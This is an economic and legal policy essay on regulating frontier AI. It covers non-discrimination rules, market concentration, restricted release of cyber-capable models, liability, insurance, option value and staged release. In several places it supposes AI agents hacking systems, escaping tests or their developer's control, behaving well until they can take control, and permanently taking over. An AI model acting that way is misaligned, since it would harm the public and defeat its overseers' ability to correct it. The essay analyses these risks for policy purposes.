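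The draft would bar a provider from unreasonably favouring one customer over another in a similar position on price, speed or access, and would count the provider's own products as customers. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI* explains that the provider could still charge more for faster service. Windsurf lost users, which was a real harm, but unlike a telephone company refused interconnection in 1910, it had alternatives. It kept operating with other companies' models and later offered more than 20 models, including Claude.

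Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, has proposed applying the principle of non-discriminatory access to AI agents that act for consumers. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* describes his discussion draft, the AI AGENT Act, which he released in June 2026. The bill is meant to open platforms, but the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the Federal Trade Commission would also have to write rules for verifying agents' requests for user data.

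### Whether the market power will last

The best available shares come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Ramzanali and Rajan cite its estimates of what businesses spent on access to models in 2025: 40% went to Anthropic, 27% to OpenAI, 21% to Google and 8% to Meta. Antitrust agencies measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results:

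40² + 27² + 21² + 8² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 + 64 = 2,834

Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. The AI model market is well above that threshold, even without counting the small companies that share the last 4%.

The same estimates show how quickly the leader can change. OpenAI's share fell from half of the market at the end of 2023 to little more than a quarter two years later. By then Anthropic had overtaken it, partly because of coding tools. Narechania and Sitaraman had expected early leaders to pull ahead because their users supply data that improves the model, which then attracts more users. If this effect exists, it was too weak to preserve OpenAI's lead with businesses.

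Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a series of short monopolies can still do harm. A developer that leads for six months can cut off a start-up in one week, and the start-up may not survive until another developer takes the lead. They also think a short lead could become permanent if models begin to improve themselves faster than people can improve them. The harm to start-ups justifies a rule against discrimination. The possibility of a permanent lead is a forecast, and a legislator could act on it later if it starts to come true.

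By September 2026 some observers saw only two companies at the frontier. David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had "a duopoly on frontier intelligence", judging by market share, revenue growth and capability. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes him with approval and then calls AI one of the most competitive sectors in America. The part of his post that Townhall reproduces contains no figures. Sacks was also making the political point that the two companies could slow down without the government's permission.

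Falling prices are evidence against lasting market power. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it charged $30 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $60 per million of output. For GPT-5, a much stronger model launched in August 2025, it charged $1.25 and $10. The cost of a finished task has fallen by less, because newer models often produce long reasoning that the customer pays for. A company with market power may also cut prices if its costs are falling faster. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic were losing billions of dollars a year, so they were not yet collecting monopoly profits. They may have been selling cheaply to win customers they could overcharge later, which is the danger Narechania and Sitaraman describe.

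All this makes a stronger case for regulating chips and cloud computing than for regulating models. It does not justify controlling the price of a model, because a regulator would need months to calculate a fair price for a product that may be obsolete by then. A ban on discrimination can still work when a different company takes the lead. The EU's periodic reviews of market power would suit such a ban, because regulators could use them to lift it from a company that had lost its lead.

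### Licences without scarcity

Spectrum licensing is the telecommunications tool most like a licence for frontier models, but Wheeler rejected the comparison two years before he proposed his two steps. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he drew on his time at the FCC, which oversees more than three million spectrum licences. He had seen licences meant to serve the public end up protecting the companies that held them. Broadcasters kept their exclusive rights while persuading the government to weaken or drop the duties attached to those rights.

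He also argued that AI models are not scarce like airwaves, since anyone can download an open-weight model. A licence for the largest models would not cover the others, and he expected "pirate AI" to follow, like the illegal radio station his staff once found in a Brooklyn attic. According to a leaked Google email he quoted as evidence, one person with a good laptop could now do in an evening what had once taken a major research organisation. This argument no longer holds up well for frontier models, because a laptop can adapt an existing model but cannot train a leading one.

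Frontier models are not scarce, but scarcity is only one reason to require a licence. In an example from Wheeler's essay, Parliament required licences for alehouses in 1552 to control "abuses and disorders", not because alehouses were scarce. A safety licence for frontier models would likewise be meant to prevent harm, and its supporters would only have to show that it prevents enough harm to justify the burden it imposes.

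The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, objects to utility regulation more generally. CEI's *Misalignment by design* calls for AI infrastructure to move beyond the twentieth-century model of regulated monopoly, exclusive franchise and politically defined universal service. CEI mainly fears that a government that controls data centres, power lines and computing could use them to control everything that depends on them. It would rely instead on private ownership, liability and ordinary law.

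This is a good argument against exclusive franchises, which kept competitors out of telephone service for decades. It is a weaker argument against a ban on discrimination, which does not stop anyone from entering the market. CEI would answer that officials will gain influence by deciding what counts as discrimination. They probably would, and Wheeler's account of broadcasting suggests that the licensed companies would also gain influence over the officials.

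### Open access and restricted release

A common carrier has to serve everyone who asks and pays, but the leading developers now choose who may use their most dangerous capabilities. In September 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but the company would not name the organisations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described a plan to widen access for defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

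Anthropic has done much the same with Claude Mythos 5, which it first gave to a small group of vetted partners. The public got Fable 5, a version that routes some risky questions about cybersecurity and biology to another model. In August 2026, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that customers on Anthropic's enterprise plans could use Mythos 5 to scan their own code. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic was also extending access alongside US government partners, focusing on organisations that protect critical infrastructure and meet strict security requirements. Security teams and life scientists can now apply for access to the later Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

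Restrictions like these also shut out honest users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that frontier models kept refusing requests from many people who defend computer systems, and OpenAI made a more permissive model for those it had vetted. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the result as a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. If one bank is among the testers, a similar bank that is not has to defend itself with weaker tools. Common carriage was meant to stop this sort of unequal treatment. OpenAI also has money at stake, since Fortune reports that it regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

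There is still a sound safety reason to keep the group small. Suppose each organisation with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing the model or letting a criminal use it, independently of the others. The chance that this happens at least once is about 5% with 50 organisations and about 63% with 1,000. The danger grows with the number of organisations even if each one is respectable. Telephone companies seldom faced this problem, because each new subscriber made the network more useful and hardly more dangerous.

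Wheeler's access rules are "subject to national security and safety protections", which removes the direct contradiction. The 1934 Act also lets a carrier treat customers differently if it has a good reason. But Wheeler does not specify who would judge the reason or what proof a company would have to give. He also leaves open whether a company could withhold a capability from nearly everybody, including customers who have done nothing suspicious.

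A vague safety exception would be easy to abuse. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, accepts that Fable 5's limits on hacking and bioweapons are well justified, but objects to a restriction that stopped developers from using Fable 5 to build competing language models. Anthropic could defend that restriction as a safety measure too, by arguing that a rival might copy the model's abilities without its safeguards. The argument might be right in some cases, and a regulator would need technical staff to tell which ones.

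Ramzanali and Rajan tried to draft the exception. Their draft does not require a provider to serve a company that is controlled by a foreign adversary or appears on certain government security lists. Read literally, its clause on malicious activity and security incidents means that a provider is not required to protect against malicious activity, when the purpose was surely to let it do so. A redraft could easily fix that, but it would be harder to cover the case of Astra, where OpenAI limits access before anyone has misbehaved.

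One solution is to apply the ban on discrimination among vetted users. A regulator could publish the conditions for access, such as meeting a security standard and being responsible for an important system, and any applicant that met them would get the same terms. If only 50 users could safely have access to the model at first, the regulator would also need a fair way to choose among qualified applicants. The FCC already does part of this when it recognises test laboratories under published rules. Windsurf would have kept its access under such a system, because Anthropic's reason for cutting it off had nothing to do with security.

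Even a well-drafted exception to common carriage only permits a developer to hold back a dangerous capability. A careless developer could still comply with common carriage by selling the capability to everyone on equal terms. A legislator would have to add a separate safety duty to prevent that.

### What carries over to safety

Rules that make companies share their technology could increase the danger. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that rules might require competitors to train a shared model while each keeps its own data. That could work well for a model that detects cancer, but at the frontier it would give more companies the most dangerous capabilities. It would also make a slowdown harder to arrange. Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that they could simply agree not to build superintelligence, but ten companies would find it harder than two to reach such an agreement. Rules that only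 protect applications avoid these drawbacks because they need not increase the number of frontier developers.

Concentration creates safety risks, since a fault at a supplier that everyone uses can affect them all. But it also makes it easier for the government to act. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that a law could make cloud or model companies liable for what their customers do, which would push them to screen those customers. That works best when there are few suppliers, so it is in tension with the rest of their plan.

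Universal service applies to frontier AI in a limited way. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its cyber defence programme over six months, for local governments, community banks, nonprofits and others. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. Attackers look for the weakest target, so it makes sense to help organisations that cannot pay. However, these commitments are voluntary and the companies can stop them, whereas contributing to the American telephone fund is a permanent legal duty.

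Equipment certification is more useful. In his 2024 Brookings essay, Wheeler gives the example of Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that gave off a weak radio signal and therefore had to meet FCC limits. The FCC regulated the toy's effect on radio users and left its design to the manufacturer. Wheeler wants effects-based standards for AI as well, covering all providers and not just the largest. AI models suit this approach in one respect, because every copy of a model has the same parameters and therefore the same flaws.

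Certification is harder to apply to AI models than to telecommunications equipment because the models' risks are harder to measure. An engineer can measure a device's radio signal and compare it with a fixed limit, but no such limit exists for a model's ability to help develop a pathogen. Test results may also depend on how the user asks and what software surrounds the model. Because developers keep updating their models, a certificate would have to specify which version and safeguards it covered, and a large enough change would require a new test.

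Incident reporting needs less adaptation, though a threshold in user-minutes, like the FCC's, would not work. If an AI agent broke out of a test and its developer caught it within the hour, customers might not notice, and the incident would count as zero user-minutes even though it could be the most important warning of the year. The threshold would have to depend on what the model did and what it could have done next. As with telephone outages, the full report should probably stay confidential, because an account of how a model got past its safeguards could help someone repeat it. The regulator could still publish the cause in general terms, as FCC staff did after the 911 failure of 2014.

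## Whether lawsuits after the harm are enough

Certification and incident reporting would apply to developers that have not yet hurt anyone. A government could instead wait until developers cause harm and then make them pay for it. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of President Trump's AI task force, made part of the case for this approach on 30 September 2026. According to Asianet Newsable, he told CNBC that existing US consumer-protection and product-liability laws, along with the Justice Department and other agencies, can address harms from AI.

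Liability compensates victims, and it also gives a company that expects to pay for accidents a reason to prevent them. The company can choose the cheapest way to do so without an official's instructions. This incentive is stronger for some kinds of accidents than for others.

### Shavell's four tests

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gave the standard comparison of lawsuits and regulation. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, asked four questions: whether the authorities or the people who create a risk know more about it, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. The answers are quite different for a telephone company that overcharges and a frontier model that causes a disaster.

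When a company knows more than its regulator, that usually favours liability, because a company that will have to pay for harm uses what it knows to prevent it. A telephone company knows its own costs best, but that does not help a court much in an overcharging case. The harm is the gap between the actual price and a fair one, and the court would have to repeat the regulator's cost calculations to measure it. By contrast, the harm from an AI disaster would be obvious, and the developer would normally have known the most about its model beforehand.

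The two cases differ most in whether the company can pay for the harm it causes. If a telephone company overcharges a million customers by $2 a month, after a year it owes them $24 million, which it has collected from them and can refund. An AI disaster could cost many times what the developer is worth.

The customer overcharged $24 in a year will not hire a lawyer over it. A class action can combine such claims, though American courts have generally refused damages over charges that a carrier had properly filed with its regulator. Victims of an AI disaster would have good reason to sue but might not know whom. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (Dickinson Wright, 2026) describes a May 2026 attack on RubyGems, a registry of software packages, that independent researchers only later tied to OpenAI's agents. Open-weight models make this harder. Legal experts at an October 2026 discussion warned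 that liability may be difficult to establish when several parties have modified such a model (Keith, *Panel*, 2026).

When harm is rare, courts cost less to run than a regulator, because they do nothing until harm happens, while a regulator needs staff every year. A telecom company that overcharges does so on every bill, so setting one price for everybody costs less than trying the same dispute repeatedly.

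Overcharging therefore suits a regulator because each loss is small and the dispute recurs. The argument for regulating frontier AI is nearly the reverse, since the loss may be too large for anyone to pay. In the 1983 working version of the article, Shavell would leave ordinary accidents mainly to liability and directly constrain activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), found that combining liability and regulation is generally best, because regulators lack knowledge and injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay.

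### A precaution worth buying that nobody buys

Suppose a developer could cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 by spending $300 million a year on better containment for its models. The developer has $100 billion to lose. If it owes more than that in damages, it goes bankrupt, and limited liability protects its shareholders from the rest.

Gain to society = (1/1,000 − 1/2,000) × $1 trillion = $500 million a year

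Gain to the developer = (1/1,000 − 1/2,000) × $100 billion = $50 million a year

The precaution leaves society $200 million a year better off and the developer $250 million worse off, so a developer that considers only its own finances will not take it. The developer would need to have $600 billion at stake to break even. A few technology companies are worth more than that, but much of their value is expected future profits, which the disaster might wipe out before a court could award damages. For a start-up with $1 billion, the same precaution would reduce expected losses by only $500,000.

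However, developers' knowledge of their own models is a reason to favor liability. Suppose there are three developers, each able to pay the full $1 trillion, and only one has a model that could cause the disaster. Each developer knows whether its model is the dangerous one, but the regulator does not. If the regulator orders all three to take the precaution, they spend $900 million to gain $500 million. If it orders none to, society forgoes the $200 million net gain from making the dangerous model safer. Under liability, only the developer with the dangerous model spends the $300 million, which is the best result.

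That result no longer holds if each developer has only $100 billion, because the one that knows about the danger then has too little reason to act. The regulator could test all three models to try to find the dangerous one. Society is still better off if the tests cost less than $200 million in total and identify the right model. This is the basic economic case for testing, and it depends on the tests being fairly accurate.

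Developers may also know less than the example assumes. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told senators in September 2026 that AI agents do too much work, too fast, for humans to supervise in detail. He said that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). Even a wealthy developer will not respond to liability for a danger it does not know about.

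### Existing law and the bills of 2026

Someone injured by an AI agent can already sue for negligence. The claimant has to show that the company owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused a kind of injury the law recognises. Product liability may also apply if the court accepts that an AI system is a product. The software's lack of intent is not in itself a defence. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, told the panel in Keith's report that lawyers would pursue the company rather than the model.

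The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, fits less well because it requires intent. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that no court has decided how to find intent when a program breaks in without a human's instruction. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) suggests that a provision on reckless damage might cover a company that disables a model's safeguards while leaving it connected to outside networks. But that provision still requires intentional access to the victim's computer.

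Minnesota Lawyer adds that if such break-ins become more frequent, victims will find it easier to argue that a company should have foreseen them. Lawsuits can therefore become more effective when harm recurs, but after the first catastrophe of a new kind, a court has much less evidence that the company should have foreseen it.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a bill that would apply the hacking law to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could also go to court to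 block offences, including attempts, so they could sometimes act before any damage occurs.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, followed on 7 October with a draft called the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). This matters because the victim of a rogue agent may never have dealt with its developer. Contracts are moving responsibility towards customers. Dickinson Wright found that one large provider's updated terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Those terms cannot bind third parties, but they may shift the cost of a claim to a customer with less money and far less knowledge of the model.

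Both proposals mainly concern hacking, and neither gives a developer more money to pay damages. Murphy's threat of prison for executives partly addresses this problem, because a company's bankruptcy does not shorten an executive's sentence. But the threat would not apply to an executive whose company took reasonable precautions and still caused a disaster.

Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) warned that two earlier Hawley bills, including the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products, would set back American AI and the economy. But the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* summary says developers could keep innovating and would have a reason to put safety first. Both could be right about different products, because the threat of lawsuits may discourage useful models as well as careless releases.

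None of these proposals had become law by December 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects cybersecurity to be a focus in the Congress that meets in January 2027, but says divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Unfinished bills lapse with the old Congress, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

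Clayton no longer seems to rely on existing law alone. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that on 17 October he said companies were responsible if their products hacked websites, and that his task force was considering mandatory incident reporting. In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, similarly says that product-liability, tort and consumer-protection law already cover AI companies, but she goes further and wants Congress to consider mandatory testing.

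### Repairs to liability

Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) calls the choice between strict liability and negligence a core dispute. Under strict liability, the court does not have to decide which precautions were reasonable, a judgment that is hard to make about a technology this new. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would allow both kinds of claim, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

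But even under strict liability, courts cannot collect money that a company does not have. In the example, strict liability even gives the developer a weaker incentive than negligence does. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing if the disaster happens anyway, so it saves its whole expected bill of 1/1,000 × $100 billion = $100 million. Under strict liability it saves only $50 million, and both amounts are far below $300 million.

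Compulsory insurance deals with the shortage of money more directly. If the developer had to insure against the full $1 trillion, a fair premium would be $1 billion a year without the precaution and $500 million with it. Spending $300 million on the precaution would then save $500 million in premiums. The insurer would have to check that the precaution was in place, and so would do some of a regulator's work.

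But no insurer could sell that policy. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had only about $700 billion of capital in 2024 to cover risks of every kind. Requiring the developer to carry $200 billion of cover on top of its own assets would raise its incentive to $150 million, half of what is needed. Insurers also set premiums from past losses, and they have few AI losses to work from. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes pricing as unsettled even for ordinary agent risks.

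Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts collect some of the money earlier. When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the larger harm that the company had risked. Suppose the flaw behind the $1 trillion disaster also has a 1 in 50 chance each year of causing a $10 million near miss, and the precaution halves that chance too. There would be 20 near misses for every disaster. After each one, the court would charge $45 billion, a twentieth of the $900 billion that nobody could collect after a real disaster. The precaution would then save the developer (1/50 − 1/100) × $45 billion = $450 million a year. With the $50 million from ordinary liability, the total is $500 million, which equals the gain to society.

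The calculation works in this example because near misses are fairly common and the jury knows the odds. If there were only two near misses for every disaster, the court would have to award $450 billion, far more than the developer has. A real jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the actual damages, and $45 billion is 4,500 times the $10 million of actual damages here. American courts also normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, a condition Weil would drop. A developer that could lose $45 billion over a near miss would have a strong reason to hide it, which would undermine incident reporting.

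The October panel also discussed an insurance scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents. Congress passed it in 1957 because private insurers would not cover a severe reactor accident and companies were unwilling to build reactors without cover. Operators must now buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all operators contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, regardless of who caused it. With about 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions together come to roughly $16 billion, which is the current cap on liability for one accident. Congress has promised to consider further compensation if that runs out.

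The shared bill gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety, and victims know where the money will come from. But there are far fewer frontier developers than reactors, and twelve companies paying $166 million each would raise only about $2 billion. A cap also reduces what a company can lose, and so its incentive to take precautions. Even if the developer in the example had to pay the whole $16 billion itself, the precaution would be worth only $8 million to it, compared with $50 million without a cap. Nuclear safety does not depend on this incentive, because nobody may operate a commercial reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which also inspects the reactors.

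### When nobody is left to sue

After human extinction there would be no claimants and no courts. The developer's owners would die too, which gives them a strong reason to be careful, but they may think the danger is small or expect a rival to take the same risk. Compulsory insurance would not fill the gap, because an insurer has no reason to charge for a disaster after which nobody could make a claim, so the premium would leave out the worst risk. A permanent takeover by an AI system would have much the same effect, even with survivors, if no court could enforce a judgment. Damages also cannot restore option value, the benefit of delaying an irreversible step until more is known.

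Weil's punitive damages could still work, because the company would pay them before the disaster. But courts could award them only after a smaller failure, and there would be none if a model behaved well until it could take control.

A tax on expected harm would not need such a warning. Shavell's later survey of accident law compares liability with corrective taxes of this kind. In the example, the tax would be $1 billion a year without the precaution and $500 million with it, and the developer would pay whether or not anything went wrong. To set the tax, officials would have to estimate each model's danger in advance, which would take much the same access and testing that a safety regulator needs.

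## How catastrophic and irreversible harm changes the case for acting first

To set that tax, officials would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. A legislator deciding whether to hold models back faces the same problem. Supporters of advance control often claim together that the loss could be enormous, that it could be permanent, and that nobody knows how likely it is. These claims have different implications for policy. An enormous loss may be a reason never to release a model, while a permanent loss may be a reason to wait, provided that somebody learns something in the meantime. Not knowing the probability isn't by itself a reason to do either.

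### One model, two periods

Suppose a developer has a new model ready for release. In each of two periods, say two years, the model would bring society benefits worth 10. There is a 2% chance that the model is dangerous, and releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 600. On average, releasing now is worth:

(2 × 10) − (0.02 × 600) = 20 − 12 = 8

The regulator could instead make the developer wait for one period while it tests the model. A perfect test would stop every dangerous model and clear every safe one. That leaves a 98% chance of the second year's benefits and no chance of the loss:

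0.98 × 10 = 9.8

Waiting is slightly better, even though it gives up the first year's benefits. But suppose the test catches only a share d of dangerous models, while still raising no false alarms. A dangerous model that gets through brings one year's benefits and the loss, so waiting is worth:

9.8 + 0.02 × (1 − d) × (10 − 600) = −2 + 11.8d

Waiting is worth more than releasing the model at once, which is worth 8, only if d, the share of dangerous models the test catches, is about 85% or higher. If the test catches half of them, waiting is worth 3.9, and society would do better to release the model at once. Without a test, waiting a year gives up a year of benefits and leaves society with the same gamble, now worth −2.

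The example assumes that the loss comes only from release, so the model does no harm while the developer tests it or uses it internally. It also assumes that the loss is the same in either year and that withdrawing the model does not reduce it. In the example, everyone knows the odds, and society cares only about the average result and values next year's benefits as much as this year's. Testing has no downside except the delay, and nobody learns anything from using the model. Finally, the example assumes that no rival releases an equally dangerous model during the wait. If one did, waiting would mean losing the benefits without preventing the disaster.

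Some of these assumptions matter a great deal:

| Change to the example | Releasing now | Waiting for the test |
|---|---|---|
| None (perfect test, one period) | 8 | 9.8 |
| The test wrongly blocks 20% of safe models | 8 | 7.8 |
| The test takes a tenth of a period and catches half of dangerous models | 8 | 12.8 |
| The harm is 300 a period and stops when the developer withdraws the model | 13.8 | 9.8 |
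| The loss is 1,100 | −2 | 9.8 |

Speed can make up for poor accuracy. A test that took a tenth of a period would reduce benefits by only 1, so it would be worth running even if it caught only 9% of dangerous models.

The row with a harm of 300 a period shows the effect of irreversibility alone. The possible harm still adds up to 600 over two periods, but the developer can withdraw the model after the first, so releasing it and watching for harm is the better choice. Telephone regulators are often in this position because they can order refunds.

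With a loss of 1,100, releasing the model now is worse than never releasing it. If no useful test exists, the right policy is a permanent ban, because releasing the model a year later would still be worse than never releasing it. The size of the loss alone can therefore justify a ban but not a delay.

Suppose experts think that a 1% chance of danger and a 3% chance are equally likely. Releasing now is worth 14 in the first case and 2 in the second, which averages 8, as before. A year of research that settled which figure was right would still not be worth the wait. Releasing in the second year is worth 4 at 1% and −8 at 3%, where the regulator would block the release and get 0 instead. The average is then only 2. To justify the delay, the research has to provide information about this particular model, and general progress in estimating the danger may fall well short of that.

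### Option value

The economics of waiting comes from disputes over land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a wilderness that nobody could restore once it was developed. If people will later learn how much the wilderness is worth, leaving it alone has an extra value that a comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, independently reached a similar result and applied it to a ring road around Paris that would have cut through public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages take irreversible steps too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

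A planner in the example could make the same mistake. If they forgot about the coming test, they would calculate that a release next year is worth −2 on average. They would then think the choice was between 8 now and nothing later, and would release a model that was worth holding back.

Economists call the extra value quasi-option value, to distinguish it from an older idea about risk aversion. The OECD gives three conditions for it: uncertainty, an irreversible step, and a chance to learn more before taking that step. Advocates of delay usually emphasise the first two and say less about learning. The effect is also less certain when the choice is how much to do instead of whether to act at all, such as when a regulator decides how many customers may use a model. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people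 are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, turned option value into a legal principle. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes it as paying a premium to freeze the present situation while new information comes in. In the example, the premium is the first year's benefits, and a legislator has to decide whether the information is worth giving up those benefits.

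### Losses without a known limit

The loss of 600 was also an assumption, and nobody can put an upper limit on the losses from the worst AI disasters. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman studied this problem for climate change. Most cost-benefit analyses use thin-tailed distributions, in which the probability of an outcome falls so fast as it gets worse that the extremes hardly affect the average. In a fat-tailed distribution, the probability falls more slowly, and a few extreme outcomes can account for most of the expected loss.

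Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that uncertainty about a distribution is enough to produce fat tails, meaning higher odds of extreme outcomes. Suppose yearly growth follows a normal distribution, which has thin tails, but people have to estimate its spread from past data. They may have underestimated the spread, so they should give extreme outcomes higher odds. More data reduces this adjustment but never eliminates it. As a disaster gets larger, its odds then fall more slowly than the harm it causes rises. Weitzman concluded in his "dismal theorem" that there is therefore no upper limit on what society should give up today for one extra guaranteed unit of future consumption, unless the analyst puts a limit on how bad things can get.

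He set the limit by putting a price on the survival of civilisation, much as officials put a price on reducing the risk of one death. If the price is 1,000 times yearly consumption per person and there is a 0.5% chance of a disaster that ends all life, people should be willing to give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid it. If the price is 100 times consumption, roughly the usual estimate for one human life, his formula gives about 33%. The answer depends heavily on this price, but nobody knows the right one for a civilisation, so the analyst more or less has to make it up.

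Weitzman put the burden of proof on analysts who leave out the extreme cases, and he wanted more research into how likely those cases are and how to reduce that likelihood quickly. He did not conclude that society should spend nearly everything on preventing climate change, and he acknowledged that his model left out the value of waiting and learning. His argument therefore supports taking the worst case seriously, which may or may not require delay.

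He applied it to very few dangers. Records of past asteroid strikes keep the estimated odds of a large one low and fairly firm. With genetically modified crops, countless mutations have already gone through natural selection, which is some reason to doubt that an artificial one will take over the wild. For AI, the type of disaster matters. The damage from an attack on a software registry is limited, but the harm from a permanent takeover by AI systems has no obvious upper limit, and there are no past cases or agreed theory to narrow the odds.

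*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) supports precautions against worst cases, partly because people sometimes underestimate the value of avoiding a small chance of catastrophe. Politicians also delay precautions because voters bear the burden immediately, while the benefits may come decades later. Sunstein distinguishes risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. Some theorists advise choosing the policy with the least bad worst case under uncertainty, but that rule gives no weight to the benefits of releasing a model, so it would block release over any disaster that officials could imagine.

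### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, built option value into a model of a whole economy. Businesses in many sectors use an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster but might lead to a disaster. If a disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how powerful the technology has become, and some sectors cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that the technology is safe.

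In their illustration, the chance that there will ever be a disaster starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Under Bayes' rule, 20 quiet years reduce the chance to about 8%, and 40 reduce it to about 3%. Half of the sectors could not switch back from the new technology after a disaster, and the damage in each would be one to five times its output. The least dangerous sectors should adopt the technology first. On these figures, full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8 points.

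A faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly when the damage it could do would exceed what it produces. One reason is that the technology also becomes more destructive each year. The other is that most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a few years' delay loses only a small part of them. When the potential damage is small, a faster-growing technology should be adopted faster.

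The numbers depend on some convenient assumptions. Both technologies start out equally good, so an early switch gains almost nothing. With the smaller growth advantage, the new one is only about 27% better after 40 years. Acemoglu and Lensman set the starting chance at 20% by doubling a median estimate of existential risk from a 2022 survey to allow for lesser disasters. The most important assumption is that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology.

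Their model supports regulating how frontier AI is used more than requiring a licence to release it. Companies bear only part of the damage they might cause, so they adopt the technology too early. A tax set separately for each sector would correct this. If officials cannot set such taxes, they can ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors, for example in power grids but not in advertising, until the risk has fallen.

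Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, instead models regulators as discovering harms through actual use. This generally favours faster adoption because the harms come to light sooner, and the case is stronger if society can reverse the adoption. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, had already pointed out that Arrow and Fisher assume information arrives with time, whether or not anyone builds on the land. If building is the only way to learn, there is a reason to build a little.

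This is a serious objection to testing before release. A laboratory may never think of the trick that a million users find in a week, and people's growing dependence on a chatbot cannot show up before they have used it for months. The usual reply is to release the model in stages. In the example, suppose the developer first gives the model to 5% of users, and any danger shows itself within the first year. If the harm grows with the number of users, the trial brings benefits of 0.5 and risks a loss of 30. The developer then releases a safe model to everyone:

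0.98 × (0.5 + 10) + 0.02 × (0.5 − 30) = 9.7

This is almost as good as a perfect test. But if a single copy can cause the full loss of 600, for instance by escaping its developer's control, the same trial is worth −1.7. Staged release suits harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice or fraud, but offers little protection against a disaster that one user or one copy could start.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both ways of learning. It recommends a cap on the scale of a technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would expand the technology itself, given what it knows, and the company may go slower. In the model, the company knows at least as much as the regulator but feels the harms less than society does, or gains more from success. If such a company still stays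 below the cap, it does so because it values waiting, and society benefits too.

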